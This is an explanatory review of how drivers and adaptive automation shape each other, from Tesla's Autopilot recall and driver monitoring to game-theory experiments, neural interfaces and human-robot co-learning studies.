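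Because Tesla trains its software centrally, one owner's habits have almost no effect on her own car, but the habits of all owners together can affect every car. A replacement test on a single driver would therefore miss the feedback loop between drivers and software, because replacing her with a fixed model would not change how the software develops. A driver who supervises carefully may also receive software influenced by the habits of less careful drivers.

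The June update asks drivers to select a reason on the screen after they take over. This should help Tesla distinguish takeovers prompted by a dangerous mistake from those where the driver just wanted a different lane, but it adds no information about times when a driver should have taken over and did not. The same update shows owners how far they have driven without an intervention, and their longest streak. Some might hold back a correction to protect a streak. If Tesla counts uninterrupted miles as good driving, which is unclear from the notes, these missing corrections would bias its training data in the software's favour.

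### The Autopilot recall

In a December 2023 recall, Tesla changed Autopilot, its older and simpler Level 2 system, because of how people used it. NHTSA had been investigating the system, and its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were in some circumstances insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

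Tesla filed the recall on 12 December, accepting that the controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It did not agree with the regulator's analysis, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards*. The remedy was a remote software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had the update by the end of 2025.

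NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, sets out the five problems and the change that Tesla made for each:

- *Confusion about what was switched on.* A driver who turned the wheel by accident could cancel the steering while cruise control stayed on. A new option let drivers start both with a single pull of the stalk. With it enabled, an accidental turn switched off both, so the car slowed noticeably.
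- *Use away from highways.* The car demanded more attention when it approached traffic lights and similar controls.
- *Looking away straight after switching on.* The car monitored drivers more closely in the first moments.
- *Giving up supervision.* Drivers lost Autopilot for a week after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car had a cabin camera.
- *Warnings that were easy to miss.* The text became larger and, in two models, moved higher on the screen.

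The suspension may have the least effect on the most practised drivers, because they have learned to answer reminders before they escalate, as drivers did in Mueller's study before the recall. But under the new rules frequent warnings can also count towards a suspension, so the effect depends on how many warnings Tesla allows before suspending a driver.

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. It had found 20 crashes of cars with the update installed. In nine, the car hit something in its path, in six it lost grip, and in five the driver had accidentally cancelled the steering. These crashes show that the problems persisted, but not whether crashes had become rarer, which depends on the distance driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without Autopilot.

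NHTSA also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could switch it on or off, even while driving. Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy". The covered-camera test partly supports him, but it does not show how the warnings performed when the camera had a view of the driver.

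Tesla also changed the remedy itself, altering the sensitivity and timing of the extra monitoring after Autopilot starts. It released separate updates to reduce skids on wet roads and high-speed collisions in turning lanes, and NHTSA wanted to know why these were not part of the recall. Partly because of changes like these, experts at a workshop described in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) proposed safety certification that continues as updates arrive.

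NHTSA also asked for weekly counts of hands-on-wheel warnings, but these counts are hard to interpret. If warnings fell after the recall, drivers might have been paying more attention or become better at satisfying the sensor.

The regulator does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. In July it closed a different Tesla investigation, which Reuters covered in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

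### Driver monitoring in Tesla's supervised system

The recall inquiry excludes Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which handles junctions and city streets as well as highways. This system monitors the driver with the cabin camera and the torque sensor. The June 2026 update improved its tracking of the driver's gaze, including when the driver wears glasses or the light changes.

Tesla has given drivers conflicting messages about how closely to supervise its self-driving software. In December 2025, when a user asked whether the latest version allowed texting at the wheel, chief executive Elon Musk replied that it did, "depending on context of surrounding traffic", though safety experts told Fortune (2025) that this is illegal. Tesla's written terms were still strict in November 2026, when Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that they require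 even the 93-year-old in the company's advertisement to watch the road.

Some drivers appear to get past the monitoring. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a September letter from Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi. He cited 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that seem to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. He asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards with the camera obstructed, or with drivers using sunglasses or hats to interfere with it. The videos suggest that the monitoring can fail, but they don't show how often it does. NHTSA was running two investigations of the supervised system, one into traffic violations and the other into whether it misses hazards or fails to warn drivers when visibility is poor.

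Tesla wants European regulators to relax their requirements so that the system need not prompt drivers to hold the wheel while the camera can see them, and may begin manoeuvres regardless of the driver state it detects. Tesla reports that cars using the system have 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile, depending on road type, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic density, weather or time of day, all of which could affect when drivers choose to use the system.

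Tesla reports, as evidence that drivers stay attentive, that only 2.5 per cent of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after an attention warning. This has the same weakness as counting uncorrected driving as approval. When there is no warning, the monitoring has detected no inattention, but that would also be true if it had failed to notice a sleeping driver. Tesla has more direct evidence from Europe, where drivers made at least one relevant check before more than 90 per cent of lane changes. But they were driving the company's engineering vehicles, and a glance at the car's screen counted as a check.

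## Models of two sides adapting to each other

If software takes a driver's lack of corrections as approval and gives her more help, she has even less reason to correct it. Mathematical models can show where this loop would end if drivers and software followed particular rules. The month-long studies of Volvo and Tesla drivers could not show this, because they measured changes only in the drivers.

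### A loss that total performance hides

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding about real drivers. Let h be the driver's share of the work of keeping the car safe, and m the automation's share. Together they produce the performance p:

p = h + m

The driver considers a performance of 0.9 good enough, while the engineers have given the automation a target of 1.0. After each trip, each side changes its share by a tenth of the gap between p and its own target:

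new h = h − 0.1 × (p − 0.9)

new m = m + 0.1 × (1.0 − p)

Suppose h starts at 0.60 and m at 0.35, so p is 0.95. This is 0.05 more than the driver needs, so she eases off by 0.005. It is also 0.05 short of the automation's target, so the automation adds 0.005. The two changes cancel out, so p is still 0.95 on the next trip and both changes repeat. The driver's share falls to 0.30 after 60 trips and to zero after 120, which is twelve weeks for someone who commutes both ways five days a week.

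A manufacturer that recorded only p would see a steady system and would notice the loss only when the automation failed. Performance would be 0.60 if the automation failed on the first trip, but 0.10 if it failed after 100 trips. Once the driver's share has reached zero, the automation keeps improving until p is 1.0, so p is highest after she has stopped contributing.

If the driver closes a fraction a of her gap after each trip and the automation closes a fraction b of its own, the driver's share eventually falls at a constant rate:

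loss per trip = (automation's target − driver's target) × a × b / (a + b)

The loss is zero if either a or b is zero, so the drift passes the replacement test for emergent behaviour. If the driver always contributed 0.60, the automation would rise to 0.40 and stop. If the automation always contributed 0.35, the driver would ease off to 0.55 and stop. Slower learning only delays the outcome; halving both fractions doubles the time to 240 trips.

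Changing the targets or limiting the automation has a larger effect:

| Version | Driver's share | Automation's share | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's target 0.9, automation's 1.0 | 0.60 to 0 in 120 trips | 0.35 to 0.95 | Stays at 0.95 |
| Both targets 0.95 | Stays at 0.60 | Stays at 0.35 | Stays at 0.95 |
| Driver's target 1.0, automation's 0.9 | 0.60 to 0.95 | 0.35 to 0 in 70 trips | Stays at 0.95 |
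| Original targets, automation capped at 0.4 | Settles at 0.50 | Settles at 0.40 | Falls to 0.90 |

Equal targets stop the drift because one level of performance then satisfies both sides. Reversed targets lead to disuse, as the driver does more and more until a useful system contributes nothing. If the automation's support is capped, it reaches its limit after ten trips, and the driver keeps reducing her effort until their combined performance is only just good enough for her. The cap therefore keeps the driver involved but reduces performance somewhat.

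The loop between the commuter and her car, which Melman and colleagues describe in words, is a progressive replacement of this kind. The commuter also drives faster as she relaxes, and the model covers this if h stands for her net contribution to safety, which she can lower by driving faster or steering less. Melman and colleagues see the loop as one case of a wider problem, in which people behave in ways engineers did not expect, software learns from that behaviour, and people then respond to the changed software.

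Whether real drivers would drift like this depends on what they do with a surplus. A satisficing driver, content with anything between 0.9 and 1.0, would not ease off at 0.95, and the automation would rise to 0.40 and stop there. The simulator drivers who gave up about half of their extra margin in a wide lane fit neither version exactly.

### A game with a bar on a screen

The drift model starts with rules for how each side changes. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, instead starts with each side's goal and is used to work out which behaviours the two could settle into.

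Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested such predictions on people playing against learning algorithms. The journal *Scientific Reports* published a version in 2025. They ran three online experiments, each with a different group of 20 people. Participants moved a cursor from side to side to keep a bar as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position and on a number that the machine chose and participants could not see.

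In this game, h is the position of the cursor, from −1 at the left edge of the window to +1 at the right, and m is the machine's number. Each side has a cost to minimise:

person's cost = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine's cost = m²/2 + h² − hm

The bar showed the square root of the person's cost, which made small differences easier to see. The person's cost is zero when h is 0.1 and m is 0.7, and the machine's cost is zero when both are 0. Chasnov and colleagues chose these formulas so that the two goals would neither coincide nor directly conflict, and different ways of playing would lead to different values of h and m.

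At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither side can lower its cost by changing only its own action. To find it, hold m fixed and look for the h at which the person's cost stops falling, which is where its derivative is zero:

h − m/3 + 2/15 = 0, so h = m/3 − 2/15

Doing the same for the machine, with h fixed, gives m − h = 0, so m = h. Both conditions hold only when h and m are −0.2.

At a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one side leads, choosing its action with the other side's response in mind. Suppose the person leads. Since the machine's best response is m = h, she can replace m with h in her own cost:

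person's cost = 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096

This is lowest where 0.8h − 0.16 = 0, so h and m are both 0.2. Her cost there is 0.080, compared with 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium. The machine's cost is 0.020 at both points.

A person can still leave the better point through a series of moves that each lower her cost at the time. Suppose h and m are both 0.2. If she moves the cursor to −0.067 while the machine stays where it is, her cost falls from 0.080 to 0.044. When the machine follows her to −0.067, her cost rises to 0.108, which is higher than when she started. She can lower it again by moving further left, but the machine follows again, and they end up at −0.2.

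People playing against each other also tend to end up at such points. *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into movement tasks, and pairs of players mostly reached Nash solutions. When one person played both sides, one with each hand, they found cooperative solutions. The pairs' poorer results therefore came from dividing the decision between two players.

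### Choosing a rule for responding

A player can also choose a rule for responding to the other player. The rules in these experiments had the form m = L × h, sometimes with a constant added. The slope L determines how strongly the machine reacts to the cursor.

At a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*, each side does the best it can given how it expects the other to react to a small change, and both expectations are correct. In this game, h is then about 0.28, m is about 0.37 and L is about 1.35.

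At a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader commits to a rule under which the follower's own best choice produces the result that the leader prefers. An employer does something similar by paying a bonus for each sale. Here the machine leads, and its preferred result is that h and m are both 0. If it responds with m = L × h, the derivative of the person's cost at h = 0 is:

2/15 − 22L/75

This is zero when L is 5/11, or about 0.45. With that slope, the person cannot do better than leaving the cursor at 0, so m is also 0.

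Putting the four points into the cost formulas shows who benefits from each:

| Equilibrium | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leads | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leads | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### How fast the machine adapts

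In the first of their experiments, Chasnov and colleagues varied only the machine's speed. Sixty times a second, the machine moved its number some way towards the cursor:

new m = m − rate × (m − h)

At a rate of 1, the machine copied the cursor immediately, while at 0.003 it took about four seconds to close half the gap. Participants played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven rates, in random order. The researchers sometimes reversed the direction of the cursor so that participants could not memorise a good position.

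As the rate rose, the typical result moved from the Nash point to the Stackelberg point. Cursor positions did not differ significantly from the Nash prediction at the slowest setting or from the Stackelberg prediction at the fastest. However, the slowest rate was zero, so the machine held its number at −0.2. The result at that setting shows that people can find the best response to a fixed number, but not that two adapting sides reach a Nash equilibrium. The settings at which the machine moved slowly are better evidence on that question.

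The machine's speed matters because people find a good position by trying one and looking at the bar. If the machine is slow, the bar shows the effect of the person's move alone. If the machine is fast, it has already responded by the time she looks, so the bar shows the combined effect of her move and the response. She therefore learns to lead, even without being told that the machine responds to her. Chasnov and colleagues reproduced the shift by simulating a person who experiments in this way. A simulated person who always treated the machine's number as fixed would have settled at the same point however fast the machine adapted.

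Software that adapts over weeks resembles the slow machine. A driver who steers less tonight can feel how the car handles, but not how her behaviour will change the software by next month. The haptic guidance that faded above 125 km/h resembles the fast machine, because drivers felt the loss of support within seconds of speeding up. If the comparison holds, drivers should find it harder to take account of slow personalisation than of a rule that acts at once, but 40-second trials are too short to establish this.

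### A machine that steers the person

The other two experiments each had 20 trials of 20 seconds, in ten pairs, and the machine changed its rule after each pair.

In one experiment, the machine used pairs of trials to estimate how people react. It kept the same slope in both trials but added a constant in one, then divided the change in the person's position by the change in its own. It then adopted the slope that would be best for it if people always reacted that way. Over ten rounds, the slopes came close to the values predicted for the consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. The cursor positions moved towards the predicted point but differed from it significantly at the end.

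This change helped the person but left the machine with a higher cost than if it had kept copying the cursor. Predicting people's reactions better does not necessarily help a machine, because people also adapt to the new rule.

The remaining experiment used policy-gradient learning, which does not need an estimate of the person's goal or reactions. In each pair of trials, the machine tried two slightly different slopes, compared its cost function's value for each, and shifted the slope in the direction that lowered it. It began by copying the cursor, with a slope of 1. Within ten rounds, it had brought participants close to a cursor position of 0, the machine's optimum.

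The final positions did not differ significantly from that optimum, but the p-values of 0.06 and 0.07 were only just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the slopes still differed from the predicted 5/11. It is therefore safer to conclude that people ended up near the machine's optimum than exactly at it. Chasnov and colleagues got similar results when they started from another slope, used cost formulas of a different shape, or moved the machine's optimum to each of nine places.

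Given the machine's rule, the participants chose positions close to the best available, and with a slope of 5/11 no other position would have made the bar smaller. They still did worse than at the start. According to the formulas, a person's cost rises from 0.080 to 0.096 as the machine moves from copying to its preferred rule, which makes the bar about 10 per cent taller. The person still does better than at the Nash equilibrium, so whether this counts as harm depends on the baseline.

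The same method can serve a purpose that the person would endorse. The fading haptic guidance was, in effect, a reverse Stackelberg rule that engineers wrote by hand. A car that learned such a rule by itself could just as effectively get drivers to use the automation more, if its cost function rewarded that.

### Limits of the game experiments

Participants controlled one number for 10 to 14 minutes for a fixed payment of two dollars, with nothing else at stake. Chasnov and colleagues accept that a person who reasoned about the machine's strategy could reduce its advantage, and that the machine could then reason one step further, in principle without end. They did not observe this, but participants could not see the machine's actions, so they had little chance to work out its strategy. The experiments therefore do not show whether drivers who knew how their car was learning would be as easy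 to influence.

These games differ from driving mainly in that the researchers gave each person a fixed cost function. Nobody has a comparable formula for drivers, and none of the homeostasis theories fit the simulator results well. Game theory can therefore suggest what kinds of outcome to look for in a car, but it cannot yet predict how far a particular driver's behaviour will drift.

A driver's goals may also change as she gets to know the system. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) allows for this by letting the person's reward function change, partly at random, as she learns what a robot can do. The robot can then weigh showing her its abilities against doing what works best given what she already knows. In a Level 2 car, showing the driver what the system cannot do would be at least as important as showing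 her what it can.

### More dimensions and more information

Later experiments removed some of these limits. Isa, Wu and colleagues (*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, 2024) let the person, the machine or both control two numbers, with 30 people in each version. The results again moved from the Nash point to the Stackelberg point as the machine adapted faster. People were near the Nash point even when the machine adapted slowly, so the pattern does not depend on the setting in which the machine did not adapt at all.

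The researchers then showed another 30 people a grid of 49 dots around the cursor, with lighter dots where the person's cost would be lower. With this extra information, people's choices moved towards the Nash point, which was worse for them. At a moderate rate of adaptation, their costs went up.

This probably happened because the computer calculated the dots as if the machine's action would stay the same. That is nearly true of a slow machine, but a fast one responds before the person reaches the lighter dot, so the dots are misleading. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the map most when they found the machine's reactions hard to anticipate. A car display could mislead a driver in the same way if it showed how much effort she could save now, but not how the software would respond if she did less.

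A machine can also use a person's responses to find what is best for that person. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) studies a game in which a person and a machine try to minimise the same quantity, which only the person can see. The algorithm is meant for devices such as exoskeletons, which should reduce the energy a wearer spends on walking without having to measure it.

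In the simplest version, the algorithm repeats two short trials:

1. The machine holds its number still, and the person finds her best position. The machine records this as its new estimate of where she should be.
2. The machine lets its number move with the cursor, so the person now controls both. Where she takes them shows which way she would like the machine's number to go, and the machine adjusts its estimate in that direction.

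In theory, each round after the first halves the remaining error. Eighty people played this version and 60 played versions with more dimensions, and in every version the machine's estimates approached the shared optimum. Much like the algorithm that steered people to the machine's optimum, this one varies how strongly the machine responds and observes what the person does, but it looks for the person's best outcome instead of improving the machine's own.

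The algorithm needs a person who is paying attention. Isa and colleagues included attention checks at the beginning, middle and end of the experiment, and removed anyone who failed a check five times. A car cannot exclude drivers in this way when they stop watching the road. As in the earlier experiments, the researchers chose the cost function themselves.

### Interfaces that read muscles and brains

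Neural interfaces are a test in which both sides have more to learn. These devices record signals from the brain or muscles, and software called a decoder turns them into commands for a cursor or an artificial limb. The user learns to produce signals the decoder can interpret, while the decoder adapts to that user's signals.

*Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, by Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues, applies game theory to this problem and tests the approach with 14 people. Participants wore electrodes on one forearm and tensed their muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) reports that the study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and that the researchers could predict how changes to the decoder's algorithm would affect performance.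 One of them, Sam Burden, suggests that a rehabilitation device could use this to draw out movements that a therapist would find hard to explain.

The lead researcher's doctoral work, *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024), found that the decoder's learning rate affected how well people followed the target, and that an unsuitable rate could disrupt co-adaptation. The decoder's initial settings did not affect performance. Changing the penalty for the decoder's own "effort" in its cost function changed how much effort users made, but not their performance.

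That result is the closest measured counterpart to the drift model. It shows that a software setting can change how much a person contributes while the usual measure of success stays the same. An engineer who checked only how well the cursor followed the target would have missed the change. However, Madduri set the penalty deliberately, and the effort did not drift by itself over months of use.

People and machines can settle into a pattern quickly. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (2026) described a robot that helps people with wrist movements and continually estimates the person's cost function. Twenty people used it in two-minute trials. For one participant, whom the researchers present as typical, the estimates rose and then levelled off after about 20 seconds. Trials this short could not detect slower changes over weeks.

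Researchers also disagree about how much it helps for the machine to adapt. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) shows that, under its model's assumptions, co-adaptation cannot outperform the best possible fixed decoder whose user learns to use it optimally. By contrast, *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (De Santis, 2021) reports that simulated users controlled an interface more efficiently, and reached a stable state sooner, when it adapted.

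The two results are compatible, because designers seldom know the best fixed decoder in advance and real users do not learn perfectly. For cars, they suggest that adaptive software is worth having only where drivers differ in ways that engineers cannot allow for before the sale. Where one setting suits nearly everyone, a fixed system could perform about as well, and it would stay the same while the driver learns how it behaves.

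## Experiments with people and learning machines

People in the laboratory games controlled only one or two numbers, so they had little scope to divide work with the machine. In her 2025 dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, Emma van Zoelen gave people and robots joint tasks in which each had abilities the other lacked. She looked for collaboration patterns, which are recurring ways that a human and a machine come to divide and coordinate their work. In one, a person clears the small rocks from a pile, then waits while a robot removes the large ones.

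Nobody told the pairs how to work together. Their patterns would pass the replacement test for emergent behaviour in some studies but not in others, because not every robot could learn.

### A robot on a leash

In the first study, 18 students each walked a robot on a leash across a field four times. The pair started each round with 60 points, lost one every second, and gained ten for each virtual object they reached. The participant could see the goal but not the objects. A human operator, who knew where the objects were, steered the robot by fixed rules. The robot followed the participant when the leash was tight, and kept to a set route or headed for the nearest object when it was loose. The operator stood on the field in full view, so participants knew that a person was controlling the robot.

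Van Zoelen coded videos for who was leading, interviewed participants after each round, and used a questionnaire to measure how fluent the collaboration felt. She distinguished 34 kinds of interaction. Ten were stable situations, in which one way of working continued. Seventeen were sudden adaptations and five were gradual ones. The other two were negotiations, in which the leader changed in short bursts.

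Sudden adaptations often followed an event, such as a tug on the leash or the sound that marked a found object. When the robot drove over one participant's feet, the participant stopped heading for the goal and immediately began searching for objects. Fluency ratings rose over the rounds, although people who led more tended to give slightly lower ratings.

Van Zoelen describes this as co-adaptation. But the robot's rules never changed, so the study provides evidence only of human adaptation.

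### A virtual robot that clears rubble

The second study used a robot that could learn. Twenty-four people took part, and van Zoelen excluded two because of technical problems. Each participant worked with a virtual robot on a computer screen to free an earthquake victim from a pile of rocks. The robot could lift or break large rocks, while the participant could lift only small ones but could better foresee which rocks would fall on the victim. Each pair played an easier scene five times and a harder one three times. The harder scene contained a brown rock that neither could lift, and the rescue failed if it fell on the victim.

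The robot used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and reward. It kept a table of the expected score for each option in each of the four phases of the rescue, and usually picked the option with the highest score. There were three options: pick up all kinds of rock, stay passive and lift large rocks, or break rocks. Scores depended on speed and on harm to the victim, and were always negative. Since the table started at zero, untried options had higher expected scores than those already tried, so the robot went through all three in the first three rounds.

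Ratings of fluency fell in the second and third rounds, when the robot was trying its less intuitive options, and then recovered. They fell again when the harder scene appeared, and again recovered. The robots mostly learned to pick up everything in the easier scene, and used the other two options more in the harder one.

Seven participants discovered that they could guide the robot by waiting on top of a rock, which it would then lift or break. This pattern seems to have helped. Six others alternated between working and waiting for the robot, and eight did not adapt to it. The pattern also appeared in the robots' learned policies, meaning the choices their tables favoured. Robots with a guiding partner already favoured lifting large rocks or breaking rocks more often in the easier scene. The robots of people who alternated tended to make this change only in the harder scene.

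Van Zoelen takes this as a sign that a person who learns how the robot works also helps it learn. She did not test the difference between the groups statistically or compare how many victims they rescued. In the easier scene, breaking rocks could easily hurt the victim, so even if the guiding pattern improved coordination, it may not have improved the rescue.

### A robot arm that people trained

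The third study used a physical robot arm with a soft hand. Van Zoelen, Veldman-Loopik and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Embodied Human-Robot Co-Learning*, asked six master's students to take an object from it. Each student had four ten-minute sessions, with about 20 to 30 attempts in each. To limit how much the students could see and do, the researchers had them use a mouse with one hand to track an asteroid on a screen. Once a loading bar had filled, the students had 20 seconds to take the object with the other hand.

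This robot also used Q-learning, with a separate table for each of three decisions: when to approach, whether to turn its palm up or down, and when and how far to open its hand. It earned 10 points for a successful handover, plus one for each second left. It lost 10 points for a failure and one for each action it took. The student saw a matching score. After each attempt, the algorithm adjusted the values of all the choices that had led to the result. The robot always had at least a one-in-five chance of trying something other than its preferred action, so that it could still respond if the student changed.

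The researchers recorded success rates, fluency ratings, the robot's tables and which partner caused each failure. They also interviewed the students afterwards. Videos showed three ways to succeed. The robot could let go and rely on the student to catch the object, the student could tug on the object to make the robot let go, or the robot could half-open its hand so the student could take the object.

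Four of the six pairs changed their preferred method quite drastically towards the end. Most pairs did not become more successful within the 40 minutes. The researchers set five conditions for learning together, including a shared goal and a similar pace of learning. Two pairs met all five, although the figure in the paper's abstract is three pairs.

One pattern harmed performance. A student decided to train the robot to let go completely, and let the handover fail whenever it only half-opened its hand. As a result, half-opening was not among the preferred actions in the robot's table. The student rated the collaboration as fairly fluent, although the pair's success rate was low and improved only over time. The student was achieving their own goal, which differed from the robot's.

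Another student began to do the same in the last session, after realising that the robot learned by trial and error, and the pair's success rate dropped. Until then, the student had been learning faster than the robot and causing a smaller share of the failures. The deliberate failures made the recorded shares more equal, so the robot seemed to have caught up. Only the interview revealed why the shares had changed. A manufacturer that learns from drivers' corrections could misread its data in a similar way if some drivers correct the car to teach it rather than because it made a mistake.

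### Why the changes are sudden

Van Zoelen concludes from these three studies that co-adaptation usually happens in sudden shifts rather than gradually. A pair keeps to one pattern until an event in the task triggers a shift to another. Pairs could not always sustain a good pattern, and some performed poorly as a result.

The studies show that sudden switches occur, but they are weaker evidence that such switches are typical. The leash study's figure of 17 sudden adaptations out of 34 counts kinds of behaviour, not how often each happened. In the rubble study, van Zoelen classified 29 behaviours as sudden adaptations and nine as stable situations, but the sudden ones included reactions such as feeling left alone by the robot. The samples are also small, as is common in this field. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of the field, lists studies with 24, 10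 and 7 participants.

The design of the learning robots also made sudden changes more likely. A robot that has only three options cannot gradually turn one into another. Even if its learning is gradual, its behaviour can change all at once. Suppose the handover robot values half-opening its hand at 15 points and letting go completely at 5, and a student refuses every object offered from a half-open hand. A simplified learning rule is:

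new value = old value + 0.2 × (score − old value)

Each refusal scores −10, so the value of half-opening falls from 15 to 10, then to 6, then to 2.8. The robot still half-opens its hand after two refusals, but switches to letting go completely after the third, when that action has the higher value. The numbers are invented, but they show how an engineer who watches only the robot's behaviour may get no warning of a change that is already visible in its table.

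Steering support that can change its force in small steps has no such threshold. Its force could drift a little on every trip, as in the model where the driver's share of the work slowly falls to zero. Both kinds of change are plausible in cars, which affects how long a test must run.

### Giving people a way to record patterns

The pairs in these studies could not discuss what they had learned. Van Zoelen suspected that this was one reason they often abandoned good patterns, so she developed a tool for recording them. *Ontology-Based Reflective Communication for Shared Human-AI Recognition of Emergent Collaboration Patterns* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes the tool. It uses an ontology, a fixed vocabulary of concepts (such as actors, objects, places and actions) and the relations between them. People combine these on a drag-and-drop screen to describe a situation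 and the series of steps to take in it.

Ten students in AI-related master's programmes watched 14 video clips from the rubble study and used the tool to describe the patterns they saw. Their descriptions generally made sense and at least partly matched the researchers' own. The students often recorded the robot waiting for the human, but left out moments when the human had to wait for the robot. They also found it hard to express how the human was guiding the robot, and some described the partners' actions separately, without showing how they were coordinated. Because the students were watching recordings, this test could not show whether people can describe patterns while taking part in them.

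Van Zoelen's last study tested that in live teamwork by comparing teams with and without the tool, now called the Collaboration Book. Once a participant had entered a pattern, the robot could carry it out whenever it applied. Teams with the tool improved more over time, but this advantage did not last in more complex situations. Participants with the tool also rated the collaboration much more positively.

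However, the tool encouraged people to take control of the robot, which ended the mutual adaptation that the other teams still had. This is probably because a recorded pattern works as an instruction that fixes what the robot will do, so the robot has less chance to learn from its partner's behaviour and the partner has less need to adjust to the robot.

Whether that is a loss depends on what the designers want. Van Zoelen wanted robots to be partners, and argues that partnership requires people to accept that the machine is better at some things. If designers mainly want a person to be able to be accountable for what the machine does, a robot that follows explicit instructions may suit them better than one that keeps adapting, at least in situations the instructions cover.

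In a follow-up, *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory*, Kim, van Zoelen and Neerincx (2026) tested whether patterns recorded by some people could help others. They collected 209 patterns from earlier studies and used a neural network to sort them into five groups. They then loaded a typical pattern from the group with the highest rescue rate into the robot before it worked with a new partner. In a study with 20 participants, this raised the share of successful rescues from 25.7 to 41.3 per cent and cut the average time by 283 seconds. The benefit was largest in the early rounds.

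The 38 patterns in the chosen group included no human actions. They consisted almost entirely of two robot actions in a row, and Kim and colleagues chose the group partly because the patterns were simple. The robot therefore did better with a routine that depended less on its partner. This fits the finding that recorded patterns can improve results while reducing mutual adaptation, although here the researchers, not the participants, chose the pattern.

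Better understanding also does not guarantee better results. *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning* reports an experiment in which researchers added planned exchanges between a person and a robot that a human secretly operated. The exchanges helped people understand both the robot and the teamwork better, but the researchers detected no effect on fluency or team performance.

### A robot that decides whether to guide or follow

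Van Zoelen's learning robots had no model of their human partners, and she argues that a machine does not need one to adapt well. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) instead had a robot estimate how willing its partner was to adapt.

In the main task, a person and a robot carry a table out of a room and must agree on which way to turn it. One way is better because it gives the robot's sensors a clearer view of the door. In the model, people respond to the last few steps of the interaction, and each person has an adaptability, which is the probability that she will switch to the robot's way when the two disagree. The robot cannot observe this probability, so it infers it from what she does.

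Suppose the robot considers only two types of partner, who switch with a probability of either 0.75 or 0.25 at each disagreement, and starts with even odds. If she refuses to switch twice, the calculation is:

odds that she is the adaptable type = (0.25 / 0.75)² = 1 to 9

The robot now estimates a 10 per cent probability that she is adaptable. At some point it becomes better to give way and turn the table as she prefers, because insisting would waste time and could reduce her trust in the robot. With a more adaptable partner, the robot persists a little longer and she switches to the better way of turning the table.

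The researchers tested this online with 69 people, who worked with a simulated robot. When the robot estimated participants' adaptability, 57 per cent of them changed to the better way, compared with 26 per cent when it learned to follow their preference. Participants also rated the robot that estimated adaptability as more trustworthy than one that always insisted on the better way.

In this experiment, the participants changed their strategy in response to the robot, and the robot changed its actions in response to them, although its underlying model of people stayed the same. The method depends on the designers being right about which way is better. Van Zoelen criticises such research for usually measuring how well the team performs, with little attention to how the partners reach that result.

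### Bias that passes between people and AI

People also adapt to AI systems that give them advice. In *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed people groups of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. The first group of participants had a slight bias and at first answered "more sad" about 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers exaggerated the bias, classifying the faces as "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

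A new group of people then made the same judgements, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They answered "more sad" about 50 per cent of the time before they worked with the network, and about 56 per cent of the time while working with it. The bias did not grow in the same way when people saw other people's answers. Participants often underestimated how much the AI had influenced them.

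Only one side adapted at each step. The network learned from the first group, whose members never interacted with it, and then stayed fixed while the second group adapted to it. The experiment therefore demonstrates the two halves of a feedback loop separately. Closing the loop would require retraining the network on the second group's answers. Centrally trained driving software follows a similar sequence, but a manufacturer can repeat the cycle with every new version.

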